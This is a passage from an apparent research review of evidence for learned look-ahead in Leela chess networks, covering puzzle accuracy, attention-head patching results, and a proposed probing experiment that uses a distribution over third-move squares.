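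BT4 also has a failure that resembles the forgotten puzzles. In one position, White's queen can checkmate immediately by taking on h7, but BT4 gives this move only 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, raises the mating move to 91.7%. Zeroing a single feature that detects that pawn has almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 overvalues defence here, much as Sandmann and colleagues concluded about T82. The position involves no future move, though, so it isn't evidence about look-ahead.

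BT4's accuracy on mating puzzles falls from 99.6% for mates in one to 97.0% for mates in two and 70.7% for mates in five. Look-ahead that weakens with distance could explain this drop, but so could the number of moves BT4 has to find. If a puzzle counts as solved only when BT4 finds every move, finding each move 93% of the time would be enough to solve about 70% of the mates in five.

On the 10,000 puzzles that both research groups used, Leela-CF solves 93.5% when choosing its move in a single pass, compared with 88.6% for T82 and 82.1% for a convolutional Leela network with 195 million parameters. The convolutional network's success suggests that heads like L12H12 aren't necessary for most puzzles, though the network may look ahead in some other way. Researchers could patch it too, since convolutional networks also keep a vector for each square.

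Monroe and colleagues also had Leela-CF evaluate the position after every legal move and play the move with the best evaluation. This raised its puzzle score to 97.2% and removed more than half of its failures. So even this newer network, when it picks a move in one pass, fails some puzzles that it can solve by evaluating the positions one move later.

Monroe and colleagues call their interpretability results preliminary and say that understanding how the network's attention supports planning will take deeper analysis. The searches found no look-ahead test of BT3, another newer Leela network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024) is a draft blog post by the developer of a software library for studying Leela. It was meant to make the 2024 experiments easy to run on other networks, but its section on other models is empty.

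### A feasible experiment

The main obstacle in ordinary positions is the lack of a known line, but Leela can supply one. Researchers could sample 50,000 positions from ordinary games, one per game, with equal numbers from the opening, middlegame and endgame. In each position, they would play Leela's preferred first move and then run the network again after every possible reply. This gives a probability for each square *y* as the target of the third move:

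$$Q(y)=\sum_r \pi(r)\sum_{m\to y}\pi(m\mid r)$$

Here π(*r*) is the probability that Leela assigns to the opponent's reply *r*, and the inner sum is the total probability of all the player's next moves that land on *y*.

A probe could then learn to predict all of *Q* instead of one correct square. In the earlier example with equally likely follow-ups on h4 and c7, a probe that gave each square 50% would have poor accuracy, but its prediction would be perfect. A suitable measure of the error is

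$$\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

where *P* is the probe's prediction. The error is zero when the two match, however many good replies there are.

The largest value of *Q* also measures how forced the play is. It is close to 1 when one follow-up square is nearly certain and much lower when many are possible. The researchers should separately record Leela's confidence in the first move and whether that move is a capture or check. The filtered puzzles are both forced and tactical, while ordinary games also contain forced positions that aren't tactical, such as an endgame where only one king move holds the draw.

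Researchers could test for a causal role without altering the position by cutting the link from the most likely third-move square to the first move's square in L12H12, L12H17 and L13H3. They should compare the effect with that of cutting the links from squares the same piece could reach on the third move but probably won't. In the knight puzzle, for example, the rook could stop on e4, f4 or g4 instead of h4. If h4 matters much more than those squares, the rook's general mobility is unlikely to explain the effect. They should separately analyse positions where the third move is already a candidate for Leela's first move.

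Patching would require altered positions. The researchers should choose these for their effect on the *third* move, measured after the first two have been played. Any effect on the first move would then be a finding, because the positions weren't selected for it. The researchers should measure how far the first move's score falls relative to the average legal move, before the scores are converted to probabilities. In the earlier example with three good moves, this measure would fall by 0.9 instead of 0.22 if there are 30 legal moves.

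The same procedure should also be run on the 2024 puzzles, where it ought to find the known effects. If it does, and it also finds effects in quiet positions with equally predictable follow-ups, look-ahead would extend beyond tactics. If the effects were absent in those quiet positions, that would be fairly good evidence that Leela relies less on look-ahead there. If they were absent only where *Q* is spread over many squares, the measurement could still be at fault. Leela's line could also be the wrong target, because the move Leela would play after the reply may differ from the one it represented at the start.

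Computing *Q* would take perhaps 1.5 million passes through the network, assuming about 30 replies per position. By comparison, patching every square at every layer takes more than 21 million passes for the 2024 dataset, and Jenner and colleagues ran all their experiments in about a day. The experiment would also work on BT4, but researchers would first have to search its 480 heads for ones that serve the same function as L12H12.
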